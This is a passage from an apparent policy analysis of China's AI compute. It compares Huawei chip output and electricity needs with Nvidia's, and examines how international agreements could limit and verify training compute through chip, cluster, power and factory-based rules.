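The first row is close to Epoch AI's 5 percent. The third row is close to 10 percent, and reaches it with the higher smuggling estimate. The figures agree partly because ChinaTalk took its Huawei figures from Epoch AI. A reader of the article also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials count at 16-bit precision, that is about 1.6 million H100e, which is between the second and third rows.

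The third row is the most useful for judging whether electricity can replace chips, because only chips inside China can use Chinese electricity. The fourth row better reflects what Chinese developers can do, though the new rule may reduce that figure.

The share of the world's AI computing power located in China is also falling. Chinese designers and licensed imports will add about 1.2 million H100e in 2026, while Nvidia alone will add 23 million worldwide. Without new smuggling, China's share would drop from around 10 percent to 7 percent or less.

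### The power needed to match Nvidia

Huawei's chips at Horinger need 2.1 kW of IT power per H100e, or 2.6 kW from the grid at a PUE of 1.25. To compare China's chip supply with its electricity supply, the table applies the 2.6 kW figure to one year's output of chips, assuming they run at full load all year.

| One year's output | Compute (H100e) | Power (GW) | Share of China's 2025 generation | Multiple of Huawei's 2026 output |
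|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2026 | 880,000 | 2.3 | 0.2% | 1 |
| Huawei, optimistic case for 2030 | 12 to 18 million | 32 to 47 | 3 to 4% | 14 to 20 |
| As much as Nvidia in 2026 | 23 million | 60 | 5% | 26 |
| As much as Nvidia in 2028 | nearly 100 million | about 260 | 22% | about 110 |

All the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will need about 2.3 GW. The power plants China built in 2025 can produce an average of 117 GW, about fifty times as much.

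To match Nvidia's 2026 output with Ascend chips, China would need 60 GW of power, less than half of the 140 GW that Goldman's figures leave for new data centers in 2030. It would also need 26 times as many chips, or about 39 million at Huawei's current mix. China could realistically get the electricity but not the chips. The sixth premise therefore fails, and so does the claim that electricity can make up for restricted chips on the scale Huang described.

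Electricity could become a constraint if China tried to match Nvidia's 2028 output. At today's efficiency, those chips would need about 260 GW, equivalent to more than a fifth of the electricity China generated in 2025. That is nearly twice the cautious estimate of spare supply and close to the 280 GW that Goujon and colleagues think China could provide by 2030. With the less efficient 950DT, the chips would need about 450 GW, and China would run short of electricity. To reach that point, however, it would have to obtain more than a hundred times as many chips as Huawei makes now.

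### DeepSeek's planned cluster

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is ten times the number of Huawei chips it reportedly had earlier in 2026, and half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, including those with smuggled memory.

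The 160,000 chips, at half an H100e each, would provide about 80,000 H100e. That is as much as Horinger has now and less than 6 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use the chips only to run models, not to train them.

The larger site is supposed to draw on the scale of a gigawatt. If the 950DT needs 3.6 kW of IT power per H100e, as Epoch AI expects at Horinger, the 160,000 chips would draw about 360 MW with cooling. A gigawatt could power about 440,000 of these chips, more than Huawei will make for all its customers in 2026.

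The reported schedule depends on how fast Huawei can produce the chips and doesn't mention waiting for power. DeepSeek may spread the deliveries over several years, and the plan could change. Still, DeepSeek is one of China's leading AI companies, and it seems to have had less trouble finding a gigawatt site than getting enough chips to fill it.

### What could make electricity decisive

The case for Chinese abundance looks stronger over the next decade than it does today. Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of what Epoch AI now believes Huawei alone made. If the forecast for 2028 is also too low by a factor of four, Huawei will make about 4 million H100e that year. But that would be only 4 percent of Nvidia's output, and the chips would need about 10 GW. Electricity would start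 to matter only if the forecasts are too low by much more than that.

The first large change in China's chip supply could come from memory. CXMT might expand faster than expected, or developers might find ways to run models with less memory bandwidth, which would let Huawei rely more on ordinary memory. Those methods would also help Nvidia. Once Huawei had enough memory, the number of good dies SMIC can make would probably limit its output.

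Better lithography, the process of printing circuits on silicon, would raise that limit. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and come from the Dutch company ASML, which cannot sell them to China. SMIC instead exposes each wafer several times with older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese companies to have their own advanced machines until after 2030.

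A Chinese breakthrough in EUV could quickly make electricity a serious constraint. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, assumes the world will have about 700 EUV machines by 2031. If they made nothing but AI chips from 2026 on, those chips would draw 780 to 870 GW, or more than 1 GW per machine. Fifty equally productive Chinese machines could therefore supply chips that need over 50 GW. China would first have to build the machines and then learn to run them as well as TSMC does.

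Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, has 54 percent more transistors in the same area, and it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031. Export controls don't cover most of the tools for joining the layers. But the first stacked Ascend isn't due until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack much denser circuits two years earlier. Large AI dies are also far harder to stack than phone dies. With the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1 or 2 percent of stacks with 800-square-millimeter dies would.

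Stacking would help Huawei most if memory were still scarce, because each chip could do more arithmetic with the same memory. It would help less if dies were scarce, since a two-layer chip uses about twice as much silicon. Such chips would also be less energy-efficient than real 1.4-nanometer chips, so cheap electricity would be a useful advantage, much as Huang suggests.

Together, these developments could make power the limit on China's compute. At 2.6 kW per H100e, 140 GW would run about 53 million H100e, nearly 30 times ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute from chips inside China. If Huawei reached the optimistic output of 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 and stayed there, it would take three to five years to make 53 million. Electricity would therefore probably not limit China's compute before about 2033, and more efficient chips would make that date later.

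The United States might also run out of power first. If 72 percent of Nvidia's 2028 output went there, the same share as for past AI compute, American companies would have to power about 72 million H100e from that year alone. They would need about 75 GW at Colossus 2's efficiency, or half that if newer chips are twice as efficient. Earlier chips would still be drawing power. Nvidia doesn't seem to expect power shortages to stop its customers soon. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year ending January 2028 from 70 to 75 percent. But that forecast doesn't cover the years after 2030, when a shortage could be worse.

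Suppose the United States could never power more than 100 GW of AI data centers, the amount Epoch AI assumed it would need by 2030. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 100 GW would run about 95 million H100e. At the production rate optimistically projected for 2030, Huawei would need five to eight years to match that, and American companies could keep raising their total by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. If China did catch up using chips as inefficient as today's, it would need about 250 GW to run them. China's ability to build power plants would then be decisive, because the United States would have chips it could not power.

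## What an agreement limiting AI would have to count

China's shortage of chips is a serious handicap in a race with the United States, where each side's compute matters relative to the other's. But the shortage may not stop China from breaking a rule against training models above a fixed size. Breaking that rule only requires enough chips to train a model over the limit, and a country with a twentieth of its rival's compute may have plenty.

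### Enough to compete and enough to cross a line

Huawei's campus at Horinger has the computing power of an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations per second, so at 30 percent utilization Horinger could perform about 2.4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 48 days. Colossus 2 would need less than three days, but a fixed limit on training operations would apply equally to both runs.

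The uncertainty about Horinger affects how long the run would take more than it affects the conclusion. Across Cottier and Bye's 90 percent interval for its compute, the run would take between 28 and 108 days. If utilization were 20 percent, closer to what Meituan seems to have achieved with its 50,000 chips, the central estimate would rise to 72 days.

A run of that size can produce a very capable model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training and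 calls it bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, perhaps 3 × 10^26 operations, because Kaplan said only "most". Horinger would need nearly five months for a run that large.

The same number of training operations can produce models of different quality. Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms, so a Chinese company with less efficient methods would get a weaker model from 10^26 operations. It would also need compute for experiments before the training run, and more to serve users afterwards.

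Still, these figures give some support to Huang's claim that China already has enough compute for the dangers that worried Patel. The run is possible because Huawei has already made the chips. Abundant electricity matters little, since Horinger draws about 170 MW, which many countries could supply. China's small share of the world total should therefore not reassure a regime's designers much. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

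### The same compute from three kinds of chip

Every rule has to limit some quantity, and the choice of quantity determines how the rule treats a country that uses many weak chips. The table shows three ways to build a site with Horinger's estimated compute. At equal utilization, all three would finish a given training run in the same time.

| Chip | Number needed | Total processing performance of each chip | IT power of the site (MW) |
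|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 32,000 | 40,000 | 68 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 107,000 | 12,000 | 170 |
| Nvidia H20 | 540,000 | 2,400 | 430 |

(Total processing performance is calculated at 16 bits. The power figures assume the efficiency of Colossus 2, Horinger and Zhangbei.)

### Limits on each chip

American export rules have mostly limited the performance of individual chips. The October 2022 version covered chips that had both a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower links to China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the silicon.

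Without the density limit, a company could cut the H100's design into quarters, and a customer could buy four times as many chips. Each quarter would score about 4,000, below the performance limit. But it would do as much work per square millimeter as the whole chip, so it would fail the density test.

Neither test limits how many permitted chips a customer can buy. Nvidia's H20 passed both tests, and Epoch's compute estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei data center implies that the site has more than 200,000 H20s. At 30 percent utilization, that many could perform 10^26 operations in about four months. They use a lot of power for that much compute, but a country with spare electricity can supply it.

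Abundant electricity therefore undermines limits on individual chips more than it undermines other kinds of rules, provided that somebody supplies the chips. Ansari (2026) similarly argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls in general rest on the assumption that restricted buyers can't combine weaker chips into an equivalent system, but do nothing to prevent it.

An international agreement could not simply copy these limits either. The 910C scores two and a half times the American limit, but Huawei sells it inside China without a BIS license. To cover the 910C, an agreement would have to restrict making or owning such chips as well as exporting them.

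### Limits on a country's total

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped the AI chips most countries could import. The basic allowance was about 50,000 H100e per country through 2027. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

A cap on total compute is much harder to evade with weaker chips. It counts 32,000 Blackwells and 540,000 H20s as the same amount, so a country cannot get more compute under the cap by switching between them. If anything, the cap overcounts weak chips, which often deliver less than their rated output.

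The American caps covered only imports. Chinese designers will make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, more than 20 times the basic allowance, so a cap on China would have little effect unless it included those chips.

The cap also shows that a limit can keep a country far behind the largest data centers and still leave it with a lot of compute. A country with 50,000 H100e would have had about a thirtieth of Colossus 2's current compute, but with all its chips in one place, it could still have performed 10^26 operations in 78 days.

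### Limits on clusters and training runs

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, limits the training itself. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model using more than 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These limits are strict, since Horinger could reach 10^24 operations in 12 hours, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that many for its R1 model.

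*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the draft with three other proposals from 2025 that set different limits: one by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and one by Anthony Aguirre. The table shows how long two real sites would take to reach each limit at 30 percent utilization.

| Proposal | Largest permitted training run (operations) | Time at Horinger | Time at Colossus 2 |
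|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 12 hours | 38 minutes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 5 days | 6 hours |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | 16 months | 26 days |

Horinger's limited compute offers meaningful protection only under the highest limit, 10^27. A Chinese company would have to run the whole site for more than a year to reach that limit, which would give inspectors time to notice and governments time to react. Under a limit of 10^24 or 10^25, China's disadvantage in compute hardly matters.

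Counting operations treats all types of chip alike, but inspectors can't determine the count by looking at a building. One method is to record how many hours each chip works and on what, then show that the remaining hours are too few for a prohibited training run. To be safe, inspectors would have to assume that the chips run at a high share of their peak speed. If they assumed 40 percent for a Chinese cluster that achieves only 20, its owner would have to account for twice as many operations as the cluster could actually perform.

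This is why several proposals also limit how fast a cluster can compute. The draft treaty requires any group of chips above 16 H100e to be in a monitored facility. A cluster at that limit, running at 30 percent utilization, would need almost seven years to perform 10^24 operations. The draft names Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which has about 290 H100e, as an example of a system over the limit.

The draft also applies the limit to memory, at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. The limit is meant to stop developers from splitting a large training run among many small groups of chips, but a side effect is that clusters of weaker chips come under monitoring at a lower level of compute. Ten 910Cs have 1,280 gigabytes of memory but only 7.6 H100e of rated output, so an eleventh would put the group over the memory limit with only about half the output the draft allows.

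Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10^19 operations per second (about 10,000 H100e), and Aguirre would ban those above 10^20 (about 100,000 H100e). Horinger's estimated capacity is eight times the lower limit and about 20 percent below the higher one. But the 90 percent interval for that estimate extends to 141,000 H100e, so inspectors could not tell from satellite images alone whether Horinger complied with Aguirre's limit. They would have to go inside and identify the chips.

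### Limits in megawatts

Power is easier to measure than compute, because a large site has a grid connection and a meter. But a limit in megawatts would allow countries with more efficient chips to do much more computing. 100 MW of IT power runs about 48,000 H100e of Ascend chips at Horinger's efficiency, or about 120,000 H100e of Nvidia chips at Colossus 2's. A 100 MW site could therefore perform 10^26 operations in 81 days with the Ascends, or in 32 days with the Nvidia chips.

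If a 100 MW limit was meant to keep every site to 48,000 H100e, an American company using Nvidia's chips could build two and a half times that much and still comply. A 40 MW limit would hold Nvidia's chips to 48,000 H100e but leave a Chinese site with only 19,000. China would have good reason to reject either power limit and ask for a limit measured in operations instead.

A power limit also allows more computing every year as chips improve. The efficiency of whole AI systems has grown 34% a year. If that continued for four years, 100 MW would power almost 390,000 H100e of the best chips. Negotiators could lower the limit on a schedule, but they would have to agree in advance on how fast chips will improve, or renegotiate the limit with each new generation.

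Megawatts would work better as a trigger for inspection than as the limit itself. If every site above 10 MW had to admit inspectors to count its chips, a site with weak chips would come under inspection at about 4,800 H100e and one with the best chips at about 12,000. That difference would matter less than it would under a megawatt limit, because the permitted amount of compute would be the same for everyone.

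### How much compute a regime without China would reach

Suppose the United States and its allies agreed on limits and China stayed out. The table assumes that every other country joins, and it combines the estimates of China's compute with the optimistic case for Huawei in 2030. The last column shows how many 10^26-operation runs the chips outside the agreement could complete in a year at 30 percent utilization if they did nothing else.

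| Chips counted | Outside the regime (million H100e) | Inside the regime (million H100e) | Coverage | Possible runs outside, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stock, with only legal imports and Huawei's chips outside | 1.2 | 18.8 | 94% | 110 |
| Existing stock, with all chips in China outside | 1.8 | 18.2 | 91% | 170 |
| Existing stock, with chips that Chinese companies rent abroad also outside | 2.8 | 17.2 | 86% | 270 |
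| One year's new chips, 2026 | 1.2 | 23 | 95% | 110 |
| One year's new chips, 2030, optimistic for Huawei | 12 to 18 | 100 | 85 to 89% | 1,100 to 1,700 |

(The last row uses Nvidia's expected output in 2028 for the rest of the world, which is probably too low for 2030. If that output doubled to 200 million H100e, coverage would be 92 to 94 percent.)

The second row, about 91 percent coverage, is the best estimate for today, because under an agreement that included Malaysia and the other host countries, inspectors could check the chips that Chinese companies rent there. Coverage is also stable, since it falls no lower than 85 percent for new chips even in the optimistic case for Huawei.

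The last column is much less reassuring, because the compute that China adds in a year would grow at least tenfold between 2026 and 2030, and so would the number of large models it could train. In practice it would train far fewer than the table shows, since most chips are busy serving users and many can't work together. But under a fixed limit, even one forbidden run may be too many. Coverage measures how well the regime's members would keep their lead over China, but it gives little indication of whether China could train a dangerous model.

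Chips determine these figures, so the designers of an agreement can estimate Chinese compute from chip supply and largely ignore China's power plants, at least until chips become far more plentiful.

If China joined, coverage would approach 100 percent on paper, and the problem would become undeclared chips. Smugglers had brought in an estimated 450,000 to 660,000 H100e, equivalent to six to eight Horingers. The owners of these chips have already hidden the purchases from one government and might be reluctant to report them to an international inspector.

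### Why the regime would have to reach factories

Most plans for tracking AI chips depend on the small number of companies that can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make nearly all HBM, and ASML alone makes EUV machines. Inspectors at these companies could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. Ansari adds that fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make processors below 14 nanometers in 2023.

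In the optimistic case for 2030, all of Huawei's processors and memory come from Chinese factories, so inspectors who watched only the foreign companies would miss all of its chips. The agreement would then need inspectors inside Chinese factories or, if China did not join, controls on chipmaking tools to slow production there.

Memory plants would be a useful place to count HBM stacks. A 910C needs eight stacks, so a company that received 8 million could make at most a million such chips. If it declared only 600,000, inspectors would have to ask where the other 3.2 million stacks went. Some would be in chips that failed during packaging, but inspectors could ask to see those.

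Counting HBM alone would not be enough, because Huawei's 950PRs don't use it. Inspectors would also have to count processor dies at SMIC, where the same production lines can make chips for phones. And they would need access to the packaging plants that join the dies and memory, which would be harder because many Chinese companies have packaging experience.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues define advanced chips broadly. They include any chip made at the 28-nanometer generation or better, even though 28 nanometers is several generations behind SMIC's best process. They would also halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. A rule covering only the most advanced factories would leave room to substitute older chips, much as limits on individual chips do.

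Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today because such plants are too large and complex to hide. If they are right, the difficulty with Chinese factories is mainly political. The locations of SMIC's and CXMT's plants are known, but Beijing would have to let foreigners count the chips made there, after spending years building the plants to escape foreign control.

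### Power and cooling as evidence that a site exists

Weak chips are harder to hide from inspectors because they need more power for the same computing capacity. A site with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s needs about 21 MW of IT power if it uses Ascends, compared with about 8 MW if it uses Nvidia's Blackwells. The Ascend site therefore also needs about two and a half times as much cooling.

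Cooling equipment often reveals a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably show sites above about 10 MW, because removing that much heat usually takes rows of cooling towers or large chillers. A 10 MW AI data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so the towers stand out. They cite a test in which software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. They caution that the 10 MW figure comes from this single analysis.

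By that standard, a Blackwell site would become visible at about 12,000 H100e and an Ascend site at about 4,800. China's reliance on weaker chips therefore makes its data centers easier to find for a given amount of compute. Their electricity use also makes them easier to find, because a run of 10^26 operations would take about 200 GWh of IT energy at Horinger, compared with 80 GWh at Colossus 2.

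But smaller sites look more like other commercial buildings, and a government trying to hide one could make it even harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Even the lower end is far above the 16 H100e at which the draft treaty requires monitoring, so images could not be used to enforce that limit.

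High power use doesn't prove that a site is doing AI work either. Aluminum smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. Ansari found no published study of how often someone monitoring power use would mistake something else for AI training. The problem may be worse in a country that builds as much as China. The 200 GWh for Horinger's run would be about 0.002 percent of China's yearly generation, too little to show up in national statistics. One more large load in Inner Mongolia would also hardly stand out among the dozens of data centers under construction there.

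Even when inspectors know a site is an AI data center, they can't determine its compute from its power, as the contrast between Horinger and Zhangbei shows.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that a regime should mainly track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centers. Public records already make it easier to trace chips to an owner than to a data center. Epoch has located the data centers that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but it has traced 78 percent of the chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Power and cooling are most useful as a check on what owners declare, for example when a site that reports 5,000 chips has enough cooling for 50,000.

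### Fixed limits and better algorithms

Critics of compute limits object that any fixed limit goes out of date. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in about four.

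An agreement would soon have to count small clusters too. To maintain the same protection, the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100e would have to fall to about 5 after one year and below 1 after three, when a single 910C would exceed it. Algorithms can also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

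Better algorithms also make power and cooling less useful as evidence. If they cut the computation a training run needs by a factor of three each year, then in two years a run equivalent to Horinger's 48 days would need 9,000 H100e of Huawei's Ascend chips, drawing 19 MW. After about two years and seven months, the site would fall below 10 MW, where satellite searches become unreliable. A site with today's Blackwells would reach that point after one year and nine months. The extra power that Huawei's chips need would therefore give inspectors about ten more months of reliable satellite searches.

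The objection is strongest against limits on training alone. Developers can improve a finished model by training it further, often with less than 1 percent of the original operations, or by letting it compute for longer on each question. Weak chips come closest to matching strong ones at this work. If more of a model's ability comes from these later stages, a rule on training operations would cover less of it, and China's disadvantage would shrink.

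Regulators also face pressure to raise their limits. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and some experts want to raise the figure to 10^26 as companies spend more on training. Raising it keeps the rule focused on a few leading developers. But a treaty meant to prevent a particular danger would have to lower its limit over time, because smaller and smaller training runs could produce that danger.

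One alternative is to limit what models can do, regardless of how much compute they use. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan replied that such a limit could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which raises capability without changing the pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capabilities index. Anthropic would instead combine tests of finished models with other measures, such as how much of the development work AI does, and give outside evaluators access to the companies.

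These measures track the danger more closely than compute does, but they require the developer's cooperation, and tests of a finished model come after the training that a treaty might be meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose to limit computing operations because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A government that distrusts another can count chips without relying on the other's test results.

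The draft treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training, because its limits would become outdated as algorithms improved. Its designers expect this to be workable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and violations could be caught through interviews and whistleblowers. Compliance would be far harder to verify than a count of chips, since a better algorithm needs no factory and gives off no heat that inspectors could detect. Without a restriction of this kind, however, chip limits would delay dangerous models by a few years at most if algorithms kept improving at the recent rate.

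The alternative is to keep lowering the limits. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.
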